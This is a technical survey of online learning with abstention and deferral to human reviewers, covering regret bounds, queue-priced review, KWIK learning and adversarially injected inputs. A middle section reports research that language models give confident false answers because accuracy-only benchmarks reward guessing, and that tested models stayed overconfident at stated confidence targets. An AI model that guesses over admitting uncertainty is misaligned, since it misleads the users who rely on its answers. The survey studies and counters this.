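When the average is below 1/2, a variant of Algorithm 1 keeps the regret bounded. With the costs in the example and a learning rate of 0.00185 per dollar, the learner always defers if at least 22 percent of the weight is on "honest" and at least 31 percent is on "fraudulent". If one answer's weight is below its threshold, the learner defers with a probability equal to that weight divided by the threshold, and otherwise gives the other answer. The same comparison with tangents as before shows that its expected cost never exceeds the mix loss.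 With 16 experts, its regret is at most about $1,500, the cost of one and a half misses, for any number of claims.

*Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) combines unequal costs with a different reason to abstain. It gives misses a weight of 1 − τ and false alarms a weight of τ, so the best answer is 1 when the probability of 1 is above τ. In the fraud example, τ is 1/11. The model scores each case by a weighted sum of its characteristics, and the score is positive exactly when the probability of 1 is above τ.

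If the characteristics take only a few values, even unlimited data may not determine the weights, so we may know only an interval that contains a new case's score. Horowitz and Lee compute the ends of this interval by linear programming. They classify the case if the whole interval is on one side of zero, and otherwise leave it unclassified, for example while someone gathers more information.

Horowitz and Lee prove that their rule minimises worst-case regret, but only if abstaining on an ambiguous case has no larger worst-case regret than either answer. That condition could fail if the reviewer is expensive. For a decision-maker who cannot abstain, they replace abstention with a random choice and give conditions under which this is optimal.

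### A stated price for language models

Language models also have to decide when not to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models give confident false answers partly because most tests reward guessing. A test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else never penalises a guess. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for an error.

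This is the game with an abstention price of 1 − t. To convert a score into a loss, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 1 − t. A correct answer then has a loss of 0 and "I don't know" has a loss of 1 − t. An error has a loss of

(1 − t) × (1 + t/(1 − t)) = (1 − t) + t = 1.

Under both the instructions and Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, the model should answer when its probability of being correct is above t.

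| Confidence target t | Penalty for an error | Abstention price c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | 4.56 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The first row is an ordinary accuracy test, where abstaining is as bad as being wrong. The fourth row matches the insurance example. Prices above 1/2 can still be useful here because an open question has many more than two possible answers.

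The proposal doesn't require anyone to work out the true cost of an error, which Kalai and colleagues consider impractical for a general test because it varies with the problem and the user. Their target may be arbitrary as long as the test states it to the model. One model can then adjust its behaviour to the target and be the best at every target. If the target is unstated, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains does better under others.

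Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may give an admission of ignorance fewer points than a fair answer that contains false statements. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination.

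*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example of how much the price matters. Two OpenAI models had these results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, when the prompt did not mention scoring.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
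| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but at an abstention price of 0.5 its average loss is higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.52. Their losses are equal at a price of about 0.92, so o4-mini is better only if an abstention is nearly as bad as a mistake.

### Do models follow a stated price?

The 2026 version also tests whether stated targets change behaviour, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. All four abstained more often at higher targets, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 each did worse than a model that always abstains, so they were overconfident.

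Kalai and colleagues then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, and that the scoring does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess".

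A model can abstain more often without applying the target. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised the rate, but it lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

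Moon also looked for inconsistent decisions, such as declining a question at one target and answering it at a higher one. No fixed belief about the answer can justify this, yet one of the models made such decisions on up to 40 percent of questions. Poor estimates of confidence were not the only cause, because even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, whether they gave it still barely depended on the target.

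The prompt's wording also affects how often larger models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that worked for GPT-4o but not for Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the target reached 80 percent. Thirteen of 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain more than 80 percent of the time when the target was 100 percent.

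An operator can instead apply the price outside the model, by estimating the probability that an answer is correct and showing the answer only if this probability exceeds t. Raising the target then cannot increase the number of answers shown. But the estimates may not be accurate on new questions. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at a target of 0.75 than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

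Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar limit with Qwen3-14B, using a rescaled version of the same score. Training the model with this score as its reward gave no consistent gain. Training a separate copy to judge the answers worked better. On questions from TriviaQA, the source of its training data, the system with the judge answered 30.9 percent of questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong. With a filter based on the original model's confidence instead, it answered 20.2 percent and got 23.0 percent of those wrong. These figures combine targets of 0.65 and 0.85, or prices of 0.35 and 0.15. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the judge still beat the filter, but abstaining on every question would have scored higher than either.

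## Learning online when to defer to a human

When abstention has a fixed cost c, abstaining adds c to the learner's loss, whatever happens to the case afterward. Learning to defer also models the decision-maker who takes over. It trains a predictor together with a rule that sends each case either to the predictor or to someone who may decide it better.

The literature calls these other decision-makers "experts", but "reviewers" is clearer because, unlike the experts in the online game, they do not announce predictions for free in every round. A reviewer may be a person or a larger model, and the learner usually sees the answer only after asking for it.

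### The deferral loss and its surrogates

For each question x, the system either gives one of the possible labels or defers to one of the reviewers. If the correct label is y, the deferral loss is

- 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, if the system answers;
- cⱼ(x, y), if it defers to reviewer j.

A common choice for cⱼ(x, y) is a fee, plus 1 if the reviewer is wrong. The average of this sum is the earlier price formula. The abstention game has one reviewer and a constant cⱼ, whereas here the price can vary by question and reviewer, and the system has to learn it.

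David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018, extending earlier work on abstention so that a model could account for the strengths and weaknesses of the next decision-maker. The deferral loss, like the 0-1 loss, is hard to minimise directly, so Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a surrogate for it in 2020. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, credit them with the first Bayes-consistent surrogate for this loss, meaning that minimising the surrogate perfectly also minimises the deferral loss.

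The surrogate treats "defer to reviewer j" as an extra label. If ℓ(a) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to action a, the surrogate is

ℓ(correct label) + (1 − c₁) ℓ(defer to reviewer 1) + (1 − c₂) ℓ(defer to reviewer 2) + …

Suppose that for one kind of question the label is 1 with probability 0.7, and the only reviewer has an average price of 0.2. The average surrogate weights each action by 1 minus its expected loss, which gives 0.7 for answering 1, 0.3 for answering 0 and 0.8 for deferring. The surrogate is smallest when the model's probabilities are proportional to these weights, at 39, 17 and 44 percent. Deferring then has the highest probability, and it is also the best action, with an expected loss of 0.2 compared with 0.3 for answering 1.

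This argument needs unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the right probabilities for every question. Mao's 2025 thesis proves guarantees called H-consistency bounds, which hold for a restricted class of models H. They limit a model's excess deferral loss by a function of its excess surrogate loss, even if training stops before reaching the minimum. The bounds also include a term for how much worse the best single model in the class does than the best choice made separately for each question.

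The thesis proves such bounds for several families of surrogates for classification and regression. The bounds cover single-stage training, in which the system learns the model and the routing rule together, and two-stage training, in which it learns only the routing rule for an existing model. For two-stage training with constant costs, minimising the surrogate also finds a perfect routing rule if the class contains one.

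### Fewer reviewer answers during training

Standard training needs every reviewer's answer to every example. Three reviewers and 100,000 examples require 300,000 answers before the system saves any work. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number for two-stage training. The correct labels are already known, so the only choice is which reviewers to ask about which examples.

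Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate routing rules. For each example, it does the following.

1. Pick one reviewer at random.
2. Find the largest difference between the candidates' surrogate losses for sending the example to this reviewer, and use it as the probability of asking.
3. If the reviewer answers, weight the answer by 1 over the probability of obtaining it, which keeps the loss estimates correct on average.
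4. Remove the candidates whose estimated loss is clearly above the smallest.

If some routing rule has zero surrogate loss and every example has at least one reviewer who is right, the expected number of queries grows like √T for T examples, or like log T under a sharper analysis. In experiments, the method was as accurate as standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries. Part of this saving comes from asking at most one reviewer per example, which limits the algorithm to a third of the possible queries when there are three reviewers.

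The guarantee on the final rule is loose. With 1,000 candidate rules, three reviewers and a million examples, it bounds the excess surrogate loss by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 percent confidence.

### Reviewers who come and go

Dang and colleagues study online deferral to reviewers whose availability and skill change over time. In each round, the learner sees a question and a list of available reviewers, then either answers the question itself or defers to one of them. An adversary may choose the questions and the lists in advance, but the labels are random, with probabilities that depend on the question and the round.

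After each decision, the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. If it answered, it learns whether it was right. If it deferred, it learns whether the reviewer was right and what the deferral cost.

The algorithm keeps a linear score for each label and each reviewer, and usually takes the available action with the highest score. In round t, it instead picks an action at random with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. These random choices let it learn about actions it would otherwise avoid, and it makes about 15,000 of them over a million rounds.

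The comparator is the best fixed linear rule in hindsight, which may also defer. The regret bound of Dang and colleagues is of order T^(2/3) and grows with the number of labels and reviewers. It assumes that a single linear rule minimises the expected surrogate on every question. With their surrogate, such a rule must give every inferior action a score of exactly −1, apart from ties. A linear rule can seldom do this if the questions vary continuously.

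A second theorem lowers the rate to √T, but only where deferral is pointless. It requires the best action to have nearly all of the weight, measured as in the earlier example, where deferring had 44 percent. For a million rounds, the best action needs 99.9 percent. The labels' weights always add up to 1 and a reviewer's weight is at most 1, so no reviewer can have more than half of the total. The condition therefore holds only if one label is almost certain and every available reviewer has an expected loss close to 1. Dang and colleagues call this a theoretical low-noise regime and do not claim that it describes their data.

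Dang and colleagues simulate the reviewers in most of their experiments. In one, the learner sorts 100,000 news articles into four topics, and each reviewer is always right on two topics and guesses on the others. Another experiment uses real people's answers from CIFAR10H, a set of small photographs labelled by human annotators. Dang and colleagues divide these answers into three groups, treat each group as a reviewer, and assign it certain classes. They then add noise to its answers on the other classes, so the reviewers are right on 43 to 45 percent of images. The baseline uses its own answer when its confidence is at least 50 percent and otherwise picks a reviewer at random.

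| | Learner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average deferral loss | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Share of images deferred | 95% | 55% |
| Reviewers' accuracy on the images sent to them | 58–80% | 35–43% |

The learner deferred almost everything, so its advantage comes mainly from matching images to reviewers. The experiment measures the accuracy of stored labels with artificial errors, not how long people take, whether they tire, or whether their answers change when a machine sends them only the difficult cases.

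### Correcting a reviewer's answer

In the settings above, the learner uses a reviewer's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner correct the answer first. The outcomes are numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the loss is the squared error plus the reviewer's fee.

Suppose the learner's own forecasts have an average squared error of 4. Deferring to a reviewer adds 2 to the loss, and the reviewer's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with an average squared error of 1 after that bias is removed. If the learner uses the reviewer's forecasts unchanged, its average loss is 9 + 1 + 2 = 12, so it should not defer. If it first subtracts 3 degrees from them, its average loss is 1 + 2 = 3, which is lower than the 4 from its own forecasts.

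In each round, the learner either uses its own forecast or consults a reviewer. If it consults one, it fixes a correction function before seeing the reviewer's answer. The function may depend on how far that answer is from the learner's own forecast. The learner sees the true outcome in every round, but sees a reviewer's answer only if it consulted that reviewer.

Early purchases look worse than later ones would be. If the learner has discovered only 1 of the 3 degrees so far, the reviewer's forecast still has a loss of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. A learner that judges the reviewer by this figure stops buying and never finishes the correction. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total error from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. Their algorithm allows for this error when estimating a reviewer's value and favours reviewers whose corrected answers might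 still prove good.

For each reviewer, the algorithm uses exponential weights to mix two corrections, one learned from that reviewer's past answers and one from all reviewers' past answers combined. Because the squared loss is curved, the mixture's total loss exceeds the better correction's by at most a constant multiple of (log 2)/η, however many answers the learner requests. Algorithm 1 with two experts has the same kind of bound.

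Learning which reviewer to choose is slower. The full regret is of order √T log(T + 1) with high probability, assuming that the errors are bounded and that linear models describe both the best corrections and the expected losses. The comparator is a strategy that, given all the probabilities, picks either the best reviewer and correction or the free forecast in each round, before the answer is revealed.

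On four test streams, the method had a lower total loss, including fees, than seven baselines that use reviewers' answers unchanged. This comparison does not separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of better choices about which answers to buy, so Montreuil and colleagues also compared ways of choosing reviewers while keeping the correction method the same.

### A queue that sets the price

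Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose deferred questions wait in a queue. Thodoris Lykouris and Wentao Weng had already combined online learning with limited human review, but their benchmark assumed that reviewers handle every admitted case immediately.

In each round, the system receives the model's answer and a confidence level, then either accepts the answer or defers the question to a human reviewer. The model answers each question 20 times, and the confidence level is the number of answers that match the most common one. The system isn't given the model's accuracy at each level. It receives the correct answer only for deferred questions, and only after a reviewer has dealt with them.

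In the main experiments, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a review adds 0.25, and each waiting question adds 0.03 per round. A reviewer finishes a question with probability 0.35 per round, so a review takes about 2.9 rounds on average. If b questions are already waiting, a new one waits for (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 further rounds on average. The price of deferring it is therefore at least

0.25 + 0.03 × ((b + 1)/0.35 − 1).

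| Questions already waiting | Lowest possible price | Accept the model's answer if its accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 8 (full) | deferral impossible | always accept |

These are the thresholds for deferring at the end of the game. The optimal policy defers a question when the model's probability of error at that confidence level exceeds the current threshold. Thresholds can be higher earlier in the game, because a deferred question also delays the ones that join the queue after it, so each deferral raises the threshold for the next. Saketos and colleagues compute the exact thresholds by working backwards from the last round.

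The system defers more readily when reviewers work faster. In a simulation with different costs, it deferred when average accuracy was below 27 percent if reviewers had a 0.2 chance of finishing a review each round. Raising that chance to 1 moved the threshold to 87.5 percent and increased the share of questions answered correctly from 77 to 99 percent.

### Why the learner must keep asking for reviews

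The KL-PBD algorithm keeps a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level, which is the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if this estimate were true. With few reviews, the estimate is low, so the system defers and gets more labels.

Even an efficient learner must keep collecting reviews at levels where accepting the answer is best. Suppose reviewers answer immediately and a review costs 0.25, so the system should accept whenever the model's accuracy is above 75 percent. If the true accuracy at one level is 90 percent, every review there is wasteful in hindsight, since it costs 0.25 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.10.

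But the learner does not know that the accuracy is 90 percent. If it were just below 75 percent, n reviews could still come out 90 percent correct by luck, with a probability of roughly exp(−0.0725n). (The number 0.0725 is the relative entropy 0.9 log(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.25).) A learner that then stopped asking would accept every later answer at this level and never see another label, so it would never discover the error. Its regret would grow in proportion to T. To make up for a loss of that size, the probability of being misled has to shrink to about 1/T, which requires

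n ≈ (log T)/0.0725 ≈ 13.8 log T.

That is about 191 reviews in a million questions at this level. Each adds 0.15 to the regret, for a total of about 29. Levels where deferral is best need no extra reviews, because the optimal policy already defers there.

Saketos and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order on the number of reviews needed by any learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the accuracies. KL-PBD matches this bound exactly in the limit when reviews are immediate. With a queue and K confidence levels, its regret is at most of order K log T / γ, where γ is the smallest gap between an accuracy and a threshold at which the optimal decision changes. If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, the regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

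The experiments use small open Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. The next table gives the average regret of Qwen3-4B after 100,000 questions, where one wrong answer has a loss of 1. GSM8K and NuminaMath contain math problems, and MedMCQA contains medical multiple-choice questions.

| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD with a smaller safety margin | 35 | 108 | 40 |
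| Observed accuracy, no safety margin | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement score taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learning without regard to the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Trusting the agreement score works fairly well on NuminaMath, but its regret doubles when the number of questions doubles, while the best method's regret rises by only about 14 percent. On MedMCQA, the score is nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agree, the model is right only 79 percent of the time.

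The method without a safety margin fails in the way the argument implies. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, and runs with fewer deferrals tended to have more regret. The proven worst-case bound for KL-PBD is about 23,000 for 21 equally common levels at these costs, far above the regret it achieved.

The reviewers in these experiments are simulated and always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would raise the cost of deferring and corrupt the labels. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer is right 92 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. The two would agree on 83.6 percent of questions, so a learner that trusts the reviewer would underestimate the model's accuracy by more than six percentage points. If the learner deferred whenever it estimated the model's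 accuracy to be below 85 percent, it would keep deferring questions that the model should answer.

### What happens to the fast rate

None of the three online settings keeps the constant regret of the fixed-price game.

| Setting | Price of deferral | What the learner sees | Comparator may defer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | varies by question and reviewer | whether the chosen action was right | yes | T^(2/3) |
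| Montreuil and colleagues | known fee plus the remaining error | the outcome in every round, and purchased answers | yes | √T log T |
| Saketos and colleagues | depends on the queue | the correct answer after a review | yes | log T, or √T for tiny gaps |
| Neu and Zhivotovskiy | fixed | the label in every round | no | constant |

If the comparator can defer, the learner cannot guarantee constant regret even when it sees every label, as the earlier example of an expert who always abstains showed.

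The example with 90 percent accuracy isolates the effect of hidden labels. If the learner received every label, it could accept whenever the model's observed accuracy was at least 75 percent. The probability of misjudging the accuracy level would fall exponentially with the number of questions, so the total regret would be at most about 3.4, however long the game lasted. When only reviews reveal the label, the regret is about 29 after a million questions and grows with log T. Dang and colleagues' learner receives even less information, because a wrong answer or an unsuccessful deferral need not reveal the correct label.

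A changing abstention cost is less harmful by itself. In the original game, Algorithm 1 keeps its regret bounded as long as all costs stay below a fixed number under 1/2, even when the cost depends on the learner's own queue. If reviewers work in order of arrival, the cost of each deferral can be set to its own expected wait, and these costs add up to the total expected wait.

With the costs in the queue table, however, deferring is worse than a coin flip once three questions are waiting, because its cost then exceeds 1/2. The queue would often be that long, since the reviewer finishes only 35 questions per 100 rounds and Algorithm 1 tries to abstain in nearly every round on alternating labels. The number of rounds with a cost above 1/2 could then grow in proportion to T, and the earlier bound for changing costs would again allow regret of order √T.

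## When a mistake is too costly to trade against a fee

Bounded regret can still allow many mistakes. If the best expert errs on 1 percent of a million questions, the guarantee permits about 10,000 mistakes. That many may be acceptable for insurance claims but not for surgery.

A fixed price also makes mistakes and abstentions exchangeable. Suppose a mistake costs $1,000,000 and a reviewer who never errs charges $10 per case. The price formula gives c = 0.00001, so one mistake counts as much as 100,000 abstentions. Ten mistakes and a million abstentions therefore produce the same total loss, $10 million, even though an operator might find the abstentions merely expensive and the mistakes intolerable.

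The best expert is also a weak standard when the fee is this low, since an expert with 10,000 mistakes loses a thousand times as much as a learner that defers every question. Raising the penalty for a mistake further doesn't make the guarantee stricter, because Algorithm 1's regret bound for 16 experts stays near 2.2 mistakes as the fee approaches zero relative to that penalty.

Other guarantees count mistakes and abstentions separately. They need no price, but each relies on a different assumption in its place.

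### Answering only when certain

The strictest standard allows no wrong answers. In the *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK) framework of Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), a learner may reply "I don't know" but fails the whole run if it gives one wrong answer. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the questions. The learner sees the correct answer only after replying "I don't know".

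KWIK assumes that some rule in a known class is always right, instead of weighing mistakes against a fee for abstaining. If the class is finite, the learner can keep a list of the rules that fit every label so far. When all of them agree on a question, it gives their answer, which must be correct because the perfect rule is on the list. When they disagree, it replies "don't know", sees the label and removes the rules that were wrong. Each such reply removes at least one rule, so with N rules the learner says "don't know" at most N − 1 times.

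Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons A, B and C, there are six possible rules. In the next table, BA means B starts the fights and A prevents them.

| Night | Guests | Rules that predict a fight | Learner's reply | What happens | Rules left |
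|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB, AC | don't know | no fight | BA, BC, CA, CB |
| 2 | A, B | BC | don't know | no fight | BA, CA, CB |
| 3 | B, C | BA, CA | don't know | fight | BA, CA |
| 4 | A, C | none | no fight | no fight | BA, CA |
| 5 | B | BA | don't know | fight | BA |

On the fourth night, the learner answers correctly without yet knowing who starts the fights. It identifies the rule after four "don't know" replies, one fewer than the most it could have needed. With ten patrons there are 90 possible rules, so it needs at most 89 such replies, while memorising the outcome for each possible group could take 1,024.

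The method depends heavily on the perfect rule. If B had been unusually calm on the fifth night, the learner would have removed BA and kept only CA, which is wrong. It would then have answered every later question, and because it receives labels only after a "don't know", it would never have detected the error.

KWIK can handle random outcomes, but then the learner has to predict a probability instead of a label. By the formula of Li and colleagues, estimating a coin's bias to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 "don't know" replies. The guarantee covers only the estimate, so the learner may still be wrong about the next flip. A designer would therefore choose KWIK for systems that follow exact rules of a known form, where a wrong answer is unacceptable and someone can supply the right one on request.

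### A few mistakes can save many abstentions

A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain a huge number of times. Suppose the questions are 20-bit strings, and the answer is 1 for a single secret string and 0 for all others. A learner that answers 0 until it is wrong makes at most one mistake. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner may have to reply "don't know" 1,048,575 times, because any string it has not seen could be the secret one.

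Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, therefore allow up to k mistakes. They still assume a perfect rule, but their learner sees the label in every round. With N rules and k allowed mistakes, it needs at most

(k + 1) N^(1/(k + 1))

For a million rules, the bound on "don't know" replies gives the following numbers. The first row uses the slightly smaller bound of N − 1, and the last row comes from majority vote, which never abstains and at least halves the list with each mistake.

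| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't know" replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules are in the minority on each question. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner gives the majority answer. Otherwise it replies "don't know", and the correct answer then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If a majority answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain. The learner can then avoid further mistakes by answering only when all the remaining rules agree, which requires fewer than 1,000 more "don't know" replies.

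This is essentially the old puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in order. With two, they can skip floors with the first egg and, once it breaks, use the second to test the floors they just skipped. They do best by skipping fewer floors each time as they go up. Shrinking the steps in the same way lowers the learner's total from 2,000 to about 1,414.

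At the prices in the opening example, avoiding all mistakes could cost nearly $10 million in reviews, while allowing one would cost at most $1.02 million in total. An operator who accepts those prices should allow the mistake. Setting k directly is more useful when the operator can't put a price on a mistake but can decide how many to tolerate.

The general method has to keep a list of all the rules, which is often impractical. Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for particular classes. One of them applies, for example, to a patient who reacts to any of an unknown subset of 100 ingredients. When a meal contains one ingredient of unknown effect and no known trigger, the learner replies "don't know", and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is a trigger. When there are two or more unknown ingredients, it predicts a reaction. If none follows, all of them are harmless. Each mistake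 therefore reveals the effect of at least two ingredients, so a learner that makes M mistakes gives at most 100 − 2M "don't know" replies. All its mistakes are false alarms, because it calls a meal safe only when every ingredient is known to be harmless.

### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

Both methods count every abstention, including those an attacker provokes with strange questions. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model described earlier, in which an adversary secretly inserts its own questions into a stream of independent genuine ones. Abstentions on the inserted questions don't count, but mistakes on them do.

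Threshold rules answer 1 to numbers above some cutoff. When every abstention was penalized, an adversary could defeat any learner of these rules by always asking about the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff might lie. Now the learner can abstain whenever the cutoff could lie on either side of the number it is asked about. It then makes no mistakes, and its abstentions on the adversary's midpoints are not penalized.

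Wrongful abstentions, those on genuine questions, are also rare. Genuine questions are equally likely to arrive in any order. Among the first n of them, only the closest one on each side of the cutoff could have been uncertain had it come last, so the learner abstains on the nth with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 wrongful abstentions on average.

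Answering only when certain fails for some simple classes. Suppose the answer is 1 only inside some unknown interval, and genuine questions almost never fall inside it. A tiny interval could lie around almost any new question, so the learner would abstain nearly every time. Goel and colleagues instead let the learner answer 0 when the nearest earlier questions on both sides had the label 0. A wrong answer reveals where the interval is, so the learner makes at most one such mistake, and the number of wrongful abstentions grows only like log T.

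For general classes, they assume that the learner knows the distribution of genuine questions. With VC dimension d, their learner makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and at most 6d wrongful abstentions on average. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, lower both bounds with a single measure of uncertainty,

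Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d.

Here ρₖ is the probability that the remaining rules can label k new genuine questions in every possible way, and β is a number the designer chooses. For each question, the learner calculates what Θ would become under either label. If both values are above three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value, so a mistake always reduces Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to

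d log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The probability of abstaining on a genuine question is at most 2/β, so with β = T, the learner wrongly abstains at most twice on average. In a million rounds, it makes at most 48 mistakes when d = 1 and 480 when d = 10.

For threshold rules and genuine questions spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ₁ is the width of the interval where the cutoff may lie. An adversary that keeps asking about the midpoint can cause 20 mistakes, each of which halves the interval. The interval is then less than a millionth wide, and the learner abstains on the next midpoint. Genuine questions almost never fall into an interval that narrow.

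### When the genuine distribution is unknown

Operators seldom know the exact distribution of genuine inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow at least on the order of √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

The argument uses a game of, say, 10,000 rounds, divided into 100 blocks. Each block draws its questions from a new set of 100, only one of which has the label 1. The adversary secretly chooses one block to contain genuine questions and inserts the questions in all the others. Answering 0 to a new question is wrong about once in 100 times. Abstaining is wrong if the question is genuine, which has probability 1/100. Both choices carry about the same risk, so the total number of errors is on the order of 100, the square root of the number of rounds.

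For general classes, the learner in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* guarantees only T^(3α) mistakes with about d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. Choosing α to balance the two makes both grow like T^(3/4). This left a gap from the earlier lower bound, which was of order T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 with a learner that makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, and they prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also obtain essentially the same rates when abstaining hides the label.

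Since their learner cannot compute ρₖ, it searches its history for sets of questions whose labels are not determined by the other labels. Each set of k questions adds β^k to the total, where β is now a small number. A new labelled question can raise the total by a factor of at most 1 + β, while a mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, so mistakes are possible in only a small share of rounds. Genuine questions again arrive in random order, and few of them can be uncertain at any one time.

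The difference from the case with a known distribution is large. For d = 1, a million rounds and β = 0.001, a simple version of this learner guarantees at most 3,462 mistakes and about 14,500 wrongful abstentions on average. These guarantees also require the adversary to choose its questions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues prove similar rates for some classes, including linear classifiers, when the adversary can react to the learner. But their bound has an extra term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, where p is the number of input variables. With two variables and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before constants, so the bound provides no information.

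This model replaces the fixed fee with the assumption that abstaining on an inserted question carries no penalty. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work early. If it abstains on a malicious input, it waits, as a processor that never guesses would. The assumption fits less well when abstaining sends the question to a paid reviewer. An attacker could insert half a million borderline cases, and the operator would have to pay for every review even though none of those abstentions count in the guarantee. This model therefore suits a system that can refuse strange inputs with little loss but has to serve ordinary users reliably.

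### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

All these guarantees apply to learners that can continue after a mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) covers irreversible mistakes. In each round, an agent sees a situation described by n numbers and chooses an action. The action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

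Small risks compound over many rounds. If every action is safe with probability 0.99999, the average risk per round is tiny, but the probability of getting through a million rounds safely is only about 1 in 22,000.

The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. A constant bound on regret would be useless, since regret can never exceed 1. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as games get longer.

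Instead of a fixed cost for abstaining, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the risk changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations, so the agent can treat distance as a warning sign.

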